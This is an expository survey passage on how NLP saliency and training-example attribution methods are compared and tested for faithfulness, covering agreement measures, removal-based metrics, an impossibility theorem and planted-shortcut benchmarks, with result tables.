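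Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation for this reason. They compared Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the corresponding SHAP variants on four classification datasets, and Pearson's correlation was consistently higher than τ. For the BiLSTM on SST, the average τ was 0.50 and the average Pearson's correlation was 0.65. Excluding the two comparisons between closely related methods lowers these averages to 0.33 and 0.51. For DistilBERT on the same data, with all comparisons included, the average τ was 0.15 and the average Pearson's correlation was still low at 0.28. Neely and colleagues, by contrast, report that Pearson's correlation gave similar results to τ.

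Pearson's correlation isn't the better measure just because it gives a higher number. In the five-word example, the first word accounts for nearly all of the correlation, and without that word it is −0.96. This disagreement over the four low-scoring words is harmless if they have no effect on the prediction, but it matters if one of them is a weak shortcut that a developer hopes to find.

Another option is to compare only the top-ranked words, which is closer to how people use explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about what they regard as disagreement. Twenty-one mentioned different top features, 19 a top feature with opposite signs, and 18 a different order among the top features. All but one thought that score sizes from different methods were not directly comparable.

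Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into several measures. Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same position in both rankings. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, use a different measure, agreement@k. It takes all the words that at least one method puts in its top k and averages the share of methods that selected each one. For the five-word example, the results are:

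| k | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Agreement@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The same two explanations can therefore appear to agree perfectly or hardly at all. The measures also use different scales. Two methods with no top words in common have a feature agreement of 0 but an agreement@k of 0.5, because each top word was selected by only one of the two methods. Both measures are always 1 when k equals the length of the text.

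Agreement can also be low on measures other than τ. Krishna and colleagues applied six saliency methods to an LSTM that sorts news texts by topic. With k = 11, about a quarter of the average text, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement between gradients and gradient times input was 0.61, compared with about 0.25 for random rankings.

Kamp and colleagues used DistilBERT on SNLI to test how much the choice of k matters. LIME and a variant of SHAP, which both work by removing words, agreed most, especially for small k. Pairs that included gradient times input or the usual version of Integrated Gradients agreed least. Agreement rose with k for all but the most similar methods, as expected when longer lists are drawn from texts of about 21 tokens.

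They then let k vary by selecting only peaks, which are words that score higher than both neighbours and higher than the text's average. With scores of (0.05, 0.35, 0.30, 0.05, 0.20, 0.05), this selects the second and fifth words. It skips the third word, which has the second-highest score but probably belongs to the same phrase as the second word. Peak selection increased agreement for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, but only slightly compared with a fixed k of 4, and not at all compared with a k above 5. Part of the gain may come from the number of words selected, since Integrated Gradients had 7.3 peaks per text on average and the SHAP variant had 4.5.

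### Agreement depends on the model and the example

Jukić and colleagues found that saliency methods agree less on examples that a model finds easy than on harder ones. They grouped examples by how often the model had classified them correctly over five epochs of training. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between methods.

| Dataset | Easy (right 5 times) | Ambiguous (right 2 or 3 times) | Hard (never right) |
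|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| IMDB | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Type of question | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Their explanation is that an easy example contains so much evidence for its label that the prediction is saturated, as in the three-word review, and the gradients are small. If so, methods disagree most on the predictions a developer is least likely to question. This is a hypothesis, but it fits their finding that the network's internal representation changed less steeply around examples it classified confidently.

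Adding a penalty during training also raised agreement. The penalty keeps each token's hidden state close to its embedding, so that the state at "great" remains mostly about "great". On SST, the average Pearson correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.86 for the BiLSTM and from 0.28 to 0.60 for DistilBERT, with almost no loss of accuracy. The saliency methods stayed the same, so the original disagreement must have come partly from how the models represented the text. This is of limited use to someone who has to explain an existing model, because training with the penalty produces a different one.

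### Rankings of training examples

Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured agreement between instance attribution methods with Spearman's rank correlation, using 100 test examples and 500 training examples from each of SST-2 and MNLI. The influence function and the gradient dot product gave similar rankings, as did relative influence and the gradient cosine. The main difference within each pair is that the first method uses the Hessian, so the Hessian evidently had little effect on the rankings. Computing influence from BERT's last layer gave much the same ranking as using its top five layers. But methods that rank training examples by similarity correlated only modestly with those that use gradients.

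Even so, both kinds of method could find training examples that affected the model's predictions. In the removal tests on SST-2 described earlier, deleting the top 500 examples chosen by either kind lowered the model's confidence by a similar amount. A dataset with thousands of film reviews can contain many groups of examples whose removal has a similar effect.

Saliency and instance attribution are harder to compare because one ranks words and the other ranks training examples. Han and colleagues compared them by removing words from the test input. For each input, they found the tokens with the most positive, median and most negative gradient-times-input scores. They deleted one of these tokens, recomputed the influence of all 10,000 training examples and counted how many of the top examples stayed the same. If the two methods are consistent, deleting the token that most supports the prediction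 should change the top examples most. The table shows the percentage of top examples that remained.

| Deleted token | Sentiment, top 10 | Sentiment, top 100 | NLI, top 10 | NLI, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive score | 65.2 | 72.0 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Median score | 84.2 | 89.1 | 79.3 | 84.0 |
| Most negative score | 75.6 | 82.4 | 33.0 | 40.9 |

The results for sentiment fit this expectation, but in NLI, deleting the token with the most negative score changed the list most, although that token supposedly counted against the prediction. In a second experiment, training examples that contained the test input's most positive token and had the label the model predicted tended to be more influential in sentiment classification but not in NLI.

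Han and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of explanation can differ greatly for NLI, but they still partly agree. In both tasks, deleting a token with an extreme saliency score changed the list much more than deleting one with a median score, so saliency did identify words that affected influence. The mismatch in NLI was in the sign of the scores. Deleting a word from a sentence pair can also change how the two sentences relate, which a score for a single word does not capture. The study used only 50 sentiment examples and 30 NLI examples.

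### Does disagreement prove that a method is wrong?

Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model can have only one true ranking of the words behind a given decision. If two methods produce different rankings, at least one must be unfaithful.

This doesn't follow, because saliency methods don't all measure the same thing. Leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients rank the words of the three-word review differently, and each ranking is correct by its method's definition. A model may therefore have no single true ranking of the words.

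Neely and colleagues make a similar objection in both of their papers. They argue that a ranking captures only a narrow part of a model's behaviour, so several rankings might be equally faithful. For example, if two words together create a contradiction, it is unclear which should rank first. The correlation coefficient τ also barely distinguishes two of the examples they show. For a sentence from SST-2, the average τ between methods is only 0.01, although most of the heat maps highlight roughly the same words. For a sentence pair from MNLI, the average is 0.05, and the methods highlight visibly different words.

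Disagreement is stronger evidence of error when two methods estimate the same quantity. A text has only one set of Shapley values for a given output and a given way of filling in missing words. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate these values, yet the τ between them for DistilBERT was between 0.04 and 0.18 on the five datasets. At least one approximation was therefore poor, unless the rankings differed mainly among words with nearly equal scores or the two implementations filled in missing words differently. Neely and colleagues conclude more cautiously that users cannot treat the two methods as interchangeable.

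### Does agreement prove that a method is right?

Agreement between two methods is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of two methods finds the most important word in a 20-word text 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 19 at random. If their errors are independent, the probability that they are right when they agree is:

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²/19) = 98%

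If they always make the same errors, they agree on every text and are still right only 60% of the time.

Many explanation methods are similar, so they can make the same mistake. Four of the methods applied to the three-word review gave "superb" a score of 0, so a majority vote among them would wrongly suggest that the model ignores the word.

Methods that rank training examples can agree because they share a preference. Pezeshkpour and colleagues gave their methods test inputs that were themselves training examples and checked whether each method ranked the matching example first. On SST-2, the distance-based neighbour method did so every time. The influence function and the gradient dot product, which agree closely with each other, almost never did, because both favour examples with large gradients. An example need not be the strongest influence on its own prediction, so this result does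 not prove the two methods wrong. But they clearly agreed because of this shared preference, and a user could not have discovered the problem from their agreement.

High agreement can also mean that a model is simple. In a linear model with a baseline of zero, gradient times input, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all give each word the same score, its weight multiplied by its value. The choice of method therefore matters less when a network behaves more like a linear model. This could explain why agreement was higher for the BiLSTM than for DistilBERT, and why, for the BiLSTM, it was higher on film reviews than on sentence pairs. Krishna and colleagues similarly suggest that disagreement may increase with model complexity, which would mean that methods agree most on the models for which people need them least.

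Agreement also does not guarantee that an explanation is useful. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks in which attention weights correlate well with other measures of importance. They tested whether attention helped people trust and rely on a model, and still concluded that it cannot serve as an explanation. This conclusion concerns attention's usefulness to people, and attention could in principle be faithful without helping them.

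Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using agreement to evaluate methods unless they know the correct ranking, and instead use diagnostic tests that do not depend on agreement. In 2022 they also suggested asking people whether the explanations match their intuition for the task. That would test plausibility, which is a poor guide to faithfulness. Jukić and colleagues defend a limited role for agreement. They accept that it assumes most methods are close to the truth, which nobody can verify, but they argue that every test of faithfulness has weaknesses and that agreement adds some credibility alongside other evidence. How much it adds depends on how differently the methods work, so a match between LIME and Integrated Gradients is stronger evidence than one between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP.

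### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

Disagreement is a practical problem for people who use these methods at work. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees came from three companies in technology and finance and already worked with explanation methods, so they were not typical of developers in general.

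In a follow-up study, 25 participants, 12 of whom had been interviewed, looked at pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The model used no text, only seven features such as age and number of prior crimes. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. The belief that LIME and SHAP are the right tools for tabular data accounted for 23%.

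Fourteen participants said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method or the easiest one to implement, and five had no clear way of deciding.

Choosing the more intuitive explanation is particularly risky when the aim is to find shortcuts. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might indicate biased data. If the model did rely on only those two features, a user who preferred a more reasonable-looking explanation would have rejected the one that revealed the problem.

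## How can the faithfulness of an explanation be tested?

An explanation can match a user's intuition or another method's output and still misdescribe the model. Most tests of faithfulness therefore change the input or the model and check whether the effect matches what the explanation predicts.

### Removing the highlighted words

The most common test removes the words that an explanation ranks highest. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, uses two measures of this kind. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted label for the text x, and let r be the words that the explanation highlights:

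comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose BERT gives a review a probability of 0.95 of being positive. The probability falls to 0.40 when the highlighted words are removed, and to 0.90 when only those words are kept. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.55, so the prediction depended heavily on the highlighted words. Sufficiency is the second drop, 0.05, so those words were almost enough to produce the prediction on their own. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency.

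Both measures depend on how many words an explanation highlights, so a fair comparison has to fix that number or average over several. Atanasova and colleagues mask 10% of the words, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and compute the area under the resulting curve.

Even then, the two measures can favour different methods. In the earlier three-word review, where "superb" and "brilliant" are redundant, leave-one-out ranks "funny" first and Integrated Gradients ranks it last. The table gives the results in probabilities, with ties broken in favour of "superb".

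| Method | Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | "funny" | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | "superb" | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Leave-one-out | "funny", "superb" | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | "superb", "brilliant" | 0.20 | 0.07 |

With one word highlighted, leave-one-out does better on comprehensiveness and Integrated Gradients does better on sufficiency. With two words, both rankings reverse. No method can beat leave-one-out on one-word comprehensiveness, because the comprehensiveness of a single word is by definition its leave-one-out score on the probability.

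*ERASER* contains seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label, so it can also measure an explanation's plausibility, meaning how well it matches human choices. DeYoung and colleagues considered their measures of faithfulness reasonable but thought the problem needed more research.

### The objection from unfamiliar text

A model trained on complete reviews may change its output when a third of the words are missing because the text is unfamiliar, whether or not those words mattered. Suppose that masking any five words of the review above lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.70. If the explanation highlighted five words, 0.25 of its comprehensiveness score of 0.55 would not be evidence that the explanation is faithful.

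Researchers usually compare against random removal for this reason. This helps only partly, because losing a verb damages a sentence more than losing a comma. The objection applies even more strongly to sufficiency, which leaves the model with a handful of disconnected words. Atanasova and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models can stay confident after losing most of their input, even when the remaining words look like nonsense to people.

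### Retraining after removal

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced for image models in 2019, trains a new model after each removal. The new model is trained on incomplete inputs, so incomplete test inputs resemble its training data. If it performs worse than a model trained after random removal, the removed parts carried useful information.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapt the test to text. They replace words with a mask token because deleting them would change the length of the text, which can be a clue to the label. They also deal with redundancy. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model might rely only on "great", and a faithful explanation would then highlight only that word. But a model retrained without "great" can do just as well by using "liked", so the explanation would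 seem unfaithful.

Their version, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the explanation after every round:

1. Train a model and score the tokens of every text.
2. Mask the top 10% of tokens in each text.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Score the remaining tokens with the new model, mask the next 10%, and repeat.

After "great" is removed, the new model relies on "liked", so a faithful method highlights "liked" in the next round. On an artificial task with 16 features, four of which carried the same signal, Recursive ROAR matched the ideal order of removal, unlike plain ROAR.

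To summarise the results in one number, Madsen and colleagues plot performance against the share of masked tokens and compute the relative area between curves (RACU):

RACU = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked)

A RACU of 0% means that the method finds information no better than chance, and 100% means that performance drops to its lowest level as soon as masking begins. The table shows some of the results, averaged over five training runs, with the LSTM first and RoBERTa second. The last column is a synthetic question-answering task.

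| Method | SST (%) | IMDB (%) | SNLI (%) | bAbI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (LSTM only) | 15.7 | 29.8 | 36.5 | 77.7 |
| Gradient norm | 7.6 / 26.1 | 3.1 / 25.4 | 18.7 / 50.7 | 73.0 / 34.0 |
| Gradient times input | 28.0 / 18.6 | 28.4 / 16.9 | −10.7 / 41.0 | 53.9 / 22.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 37.8 / 32.9 | 32.5 / 35.1 | −13.9 / 56.7 | 25.9 / −27.9 |

No method was best across all models and datasets. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients did better than the other methods for RoBERTa but worse than random masking for the LSTM. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the extra computation Integrated Gradients needs is rarely worthwhile. Attention was among the best methods for the LSTM on every dataset except SST, which conflicts with much of the earlier evidence against attention.

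Masking can also leak the correct label. The researchers compute each explanation for the correct label, so a good method leads them to mask "bad" in negative reviews, where it supports the label, but leave it in positive ones, which may contain "not bad". The retrained model can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

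A more basic limitation is that every round produces a different model, so Recursive ROAR evaluates a method on an architecture and a dataset. It gives only indirect evidence of why one particular model labelled a review positive. A fall in performance shows that the masked words carried information about the label, but not necessarily that the original model used them. The test also requires repeated training and scores for every training text, which rules it out for slow explanation methods and for most large language models.

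### Training on masked text from the start

Retraining would be unnecessary if the original model had learned to handle missing words. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that such training should be a condition of any faithful explanation. Their definition has two parts:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict how much the output changes under a stated set of interventions, within a stated tolerance.
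- **Validity:** the model's training covered those interventions.

Gradients can fail on agreement because they measure the response to a tiny change, while users usually care about the effect of a whole word. SHAP and leave-one-out can fail on validity if the model has never seen the placeholder that stands for a missing word. The argument is that ordinary training does nothing to make these methods' scores right, though they may sometimes be right.

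A 2024 study had already met the second condition by masking words during fine-tuning. The 2026 paper extends the idea to pretraining with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Training masks each token with a probability that varies between 0 and 1, so the model is trained on texts with anything from none to all of their tokens masked. A token's leave-one-out score is how much the output's logit falls when the token is replaced by the mask, which the model has already encountered in training.

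Replacing words with a placeholder familiar to the model removes one source of error, but leave-one-out still misses redundancy. In the three-word review, it gives "superb" and "brilliant" scores of 0 because masking either word alone doesn't change the model's output. These scores meet the agreement criterion if the interventions mask one word at a time, but not if they also mask both words together.

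The proposal also doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model, because it changes how developers build models. The researchers report that their own model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

### Soft removal and a flaw in its metrics

In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed another answer to the objection. Their tests remove words at random, with probabilities that depend on the saliency scores. If every score s_i lies between 0 and 1, the sufficiency test keeps word i with probability s_i and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. The comprehensiveness test keeps word i with probability 1 − s_i.

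Each test then measures the distance between the model's original probabilities for the next token and its probabilities after removal. Let D_keep and D_remove be these distances for the two tests, and D₀ the distance when all embeddings are zero. The two metrics are:

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

Soft-NC = D_remove / D₀

Higher scores are better for both normalised sufficiency (NS) and normalised comprehensiveness (NC). The distance measure is Hellinger distance, which compares two sets of probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

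Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these metrics reward methods with higher average scores. The number of words kept in the sufficiency test is, on average, the sum of the scores, so higher scores keep more of the input, and the model's output usually stays closer to the original. The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B on IMDB. Value Zeroing measures the effect of zeroing a token's internal representation, and Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method.

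| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM on Soft-NS, simply because they kept the most words.

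The correction is to give every method the same average probability of keeping a word, π. For each text, Huang and Chan raise the scores to a power α, chosen so that:

(1/m) Σ_i s_i^α = π

where m is the number of words. Suppose method A scores three words (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) and method B scores them (0.64, 0.16, 0.04). The rankings are identical, but A keeps 1.4 words on average and B only 0.84. B's scores are the squares of A's, so α = 0.5 turns them into A's scores, and the two methods then get the same result at any given π.

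Huang and Chan tested the corrected metrics on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with five datasets, varying π from 0.05 to 0.95 and computing the area under each curve. Random scores now came last on sufficiency for both models. Grad-ELLM came first on comprehensiveness but seventh of nine on sufficiency. For one model, plain gradients and gradient times input tied for first on sufficiency but did worse than random scores on comprehensiveness.

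Huang and Chan suggest that Grad-ELLM captures the evidence broadly, while the sparser methods better identify the few most important words. Alternatively, the tests may still be too noisy to separate the methods. In an example on SST-2, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the words, and Huang and Chan could not tell whether the model needed the extra context or the methods had misordered the top words. The original objection also still applies, because each sample in their version of the procedure blanks out whole words, and they acknowledge that such inputs may differ from natural text.

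### Changing the model or the wording

Other tests check whether explanations change when they should and stay the same otherwise. A network with random weights has learned nothing about the task, so its heat maps should look different from those of a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues made this comparison for image models in 2018.

In a broader test of text classifiers, Atanasova and colleagues used five trained networks and five untrained ones with random weights for each architecture. They compared pairs of networks on the same text, assuming that two networks with similar internal activations should also have similar explanations. No saliency method was best throughout, although leave-one-out did best for the LSTM on all three datasets. The assumption is rough because the test averages activations over the whole network, which discards most of the detail about how the network works.

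The untrained networks also provided a comparison for plausibility. When the researchers scored each token by averaging the numbers in its gradient, the trained networks' scores matched human annotations about as well as the untrained networks' scores, or worse.

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, used two changes that should leave an explanation the same. The first replaces words without changing the structure of the sentence:

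- "The nun bought the son a gift because" (the model continues with "she")
- "The woman bought the boy a gift because" (the model continues with "she")

The second test replaces the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it (distillation). Both tests measure the Pearson correlation between the scores before and after the change. A plausibility test also checks whether the highest score goes to a noun whose gender matches the predicted pronoun.

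They compared gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The models were an LSTM, a transformer, and a QRNN, which is a faster relative of the LSTM. The table shows results on sentences like those above. The consistency columns cover predictions of a feminine pronoun.

| Model | Method | Plausibility | Consistency, new words | Consistency, smaller model |
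|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| LSTM | SmoothGrad | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| QRNN | Gradient times input | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| QRNN | SmoothGrad | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| QRNN | Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Transformer | Gradient times input | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Transformer | SmoothGrad | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
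| Transformer | Integrated Gradients | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

SmoothGrad was the best method for the transformer on all three tests. For the QRNN, it was the best at highlighting the right nouns (plausibility), but its scores also changed the most when the wording changed (consistency). A reader who judged the methods for the QRNN only by plausibility would therefore have chosen the least consistent one.

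However, a low correlation does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful. The smaller transformer had 4 layers instead of 16, and a network that imitates another's outputs may compute them differently. Changing the wording is a safer test, but a model could still treat "nun" as stronger evidence for "she" than "woman". Ding and Koehn also found that results for one configuration of a model did not reliably hold for another, so they recommend testing the exact model being explained.

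### Five properties compared

Atanasova and colleagues combined several of these tests in one comparison. They applied saliency methods to a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and BERT on three datasets: sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets. They measured five properties:

- **Human agreement:** the top-scoring words match those that people marked as relevant.
- **Confidence indication:** the scores make it possible to predict how confident the model is.
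- **Faithfulness:** masking the top-scoring words lowers performance.
- **Rationale consistency:** networks with similar activations have similar explanations.
- **Dataset consistency:** texts that produce similar activations in one network have similar explanations.

The table shows the average over all five for BERT, after rescaling each property to run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
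|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

A gradient method came first or second in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and the researchers concluded that gradient methods were the best overall, but this holds only for some versions. The mean version of gradient times input, which ranks words exactly as the usual dot product does, was among the worst. Ding and Koehn found the opposite in preliminary experiments, where the norm did much worse than the dot product. The results may differ because Ding and Koehn's plausibility test requires a method to separate evidence for a pronoun from evidence against it,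 which a norm can't do because it has no sign.

The averages also hide differences between the properties. Sampled Shapley values, LIME and leave-one-out were best at indicating confidence, which Atanasova and colleagues expected because these methods measure changes in the model's confidence. On film reviews, random scores had a higher average than sampled Shapley values or leave-one-out. One of the five properties, human agreement, measures plausibility. The researchers found that high faithfulness often came without high human agreement, so an average of the two is hard to interpret.

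### How to pass a test without being faithful

An explanation that ignores how the model works can pass almost any single test:

| Test | An unfaithful explanation that passes |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, any length allowed | Highlight every word |
| Soft-NS without the correction | Give every word a score close to 1 |
| Recursive ROAR | Highlight the words that best predict the label in the dataset |
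| Consistency under new wording or distillation | Score each word by its position in the text |
| Random weights | Compute arbitrary numbers from the weights |
| Confidence indication | Give every word the model's probability for the label |

Nobody would seriously propose these explanations, but real methods can benefit from the same weaknesses in the tests, as random scores did on Soft-NS. Combining tests makes these weaknesses harder to exploit. For example, scores based on position are perfectly consistent, but they fail a test that randomizes the model's weights because they do not change. Even passing several tests does not show that a method's scores are correct, because none of these tests compares the scores with a known right answer. That comparison would require planting a shortcut in the data.

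### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) presents a theorem about what users can infer from saliency scores. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output's change from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

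Suppose a user wants to know whether the output changes when one feature moves slightly away from its current value, by at most δ. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the current one, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the small range that the user is asking about.
- The model comes from a rich class, which contains models that behave in any given way inside that range and are made of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

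The user applies some rule that turns the score into a yes or no. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest probability of answering "yes" over all models for which "yes" is correct, and specificity its lowest probability of answering "no" over all models for which "no" is correct. Then, for any rule:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the score can guarantee anything better than guessing.

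A model with one feature t shows why. Let the current value be t = 1 and the baseline t = 0, and compare two models:

- Model A always outputs 1.
- Model B outputs 10t − 9 when t is at least 0.9, and 1 − t/0.9 when t is smaller.

Both models output 1 at the current value and 1 at the baseline, so completeness requires a score of 0 for both. But raising t from 1 to 1.1 leaves A's output at 1 and doubles B's to 2. The score compares the input with a distant baseline and contains no information about the model's behaviour near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has that behaviour and receives that score.

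The result shows that a positive score does not guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the output, nor does a score of zero guarantee that the feature has no effect, though both inferences are common. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made the second inference from Shapley values close to zero, concluding that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on survival.

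The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might never produce a model like B. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to infer whether a feature should go up or down to raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to random.

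None of the datasets contained text, and the theorem does not apply directly to whether a word matters, because a word is either present or absent and has no range of nearby values. Embeddings do vary continuously, but few users care about tiny changes to an embedding. The second inference still fails for text. In the earlier "not good" example, the Shapley value of "good" was 0, although deleting the word would have raised the logit from −1 to 0.

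Several uses of saliency scores survive. Complete scores still divide up the output's change from the baseline. For a sufficiently small change to one feature, the gradient answers the user's question reliably, and for a linear model all the usual methods do. For anything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the output cannot change faster than a rate L, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε. With n randomly chosen values of the feature, there is a test that never raises a false alarm and has:

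sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 runs of the model are enough for a sensitivity of 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. In one example, ten features required about 20,000 runs.

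## Do saliency methods find a shortcut planted in the data?

Researchers can test saliency methods against a known answer, which natural data lack, by planting a shortcut in the training data. If a made-up word determines the label of some training examples, and tests confirm that the trained model follows it, a saliency method should rank that word highest in any text that contains it.

Bastings and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol for comparing saliency methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still singles it out because, unlike human annotations, it provides a controlled ground truth for what a model relies on.

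### The protocol

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single word that determines the label.
2. Copy random examples from a real dataset, insert the planted tokens at random positions, and set each label as the rule dictates, whatever the text says. Adding these copies makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another with the same architecture on the original data.
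4. Check that the first model follows the rule and that the second cannot predict the planted labels.
5. Score the tokens with each saliency method and compare the top of the ranking with the planted tokens.

The planted tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", are new vocabulary entries, so no natural example can contradict the rule. Bastings and colleagues tested three rules:

- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
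- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The last two rules imitate artefacts such as "3 out of 10", where "3" means little by itself. For these rules, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens alone into some original examples without changing the labels, so that a lone token would not be a reliable cue.

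On test sets where every text contained the full shortcut, LSTM models trained on mixed data averaged 99.95% accuracy and BERT models 99.91%. The ordinary models scored 50%, so nothing else in these texts indicated the label. On the original test sets, the planted shortcuts lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 percentage points or less, so testing accuracy there would hardly have revealed them.

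For the token in context, these checks don't confirm that the model uses the context token. Every synthetic test text includes it, so a model that ignored it could also score 100%. The lone tokens in the training data make this unlikely, but testing the model on texts with lone tokens would be a more direct check.

Redundancy is another possible problem, because words of praise or criticism might also contribute to the prediction when a review's real sentiment matches the planted label. The researchers therefore repeated the test with planted tokens that always contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar.

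### Precision and mean rank

Let k be the number of planted tokens in each text, which is 1 for the single token and 2 for the other rules. For a set D of synthetic texts:

precision@k = (1/|D|) Σ_x (planted tokens among the top k of x) / k

mean rank = (1/|D|) Σ_x (position of the lowest-ranked planted token in x)

Precision measures how much of the shortcut a user sees at the top of the list, and mean rank measures how far down the user must read to see all of it. If a method ranks the two planted tokens first and thirteenth, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 13. A perfect method has a precision of 1 and a mean rank equal to k, the number of planted tokens.

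### Results for BERT

The tests used SST-2, IMDB and Toxicity, a set of Wikipedia comments of which 9% are toxic. The table shows precision for BERT on the single-token, token-in-context and ordered-pair shortcuts, in that order. Integrated Gradients explains the logit using 100 steps, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each input. Random scores have a precision of 0.10 or less.

| Method and setting | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
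|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 or L2 norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
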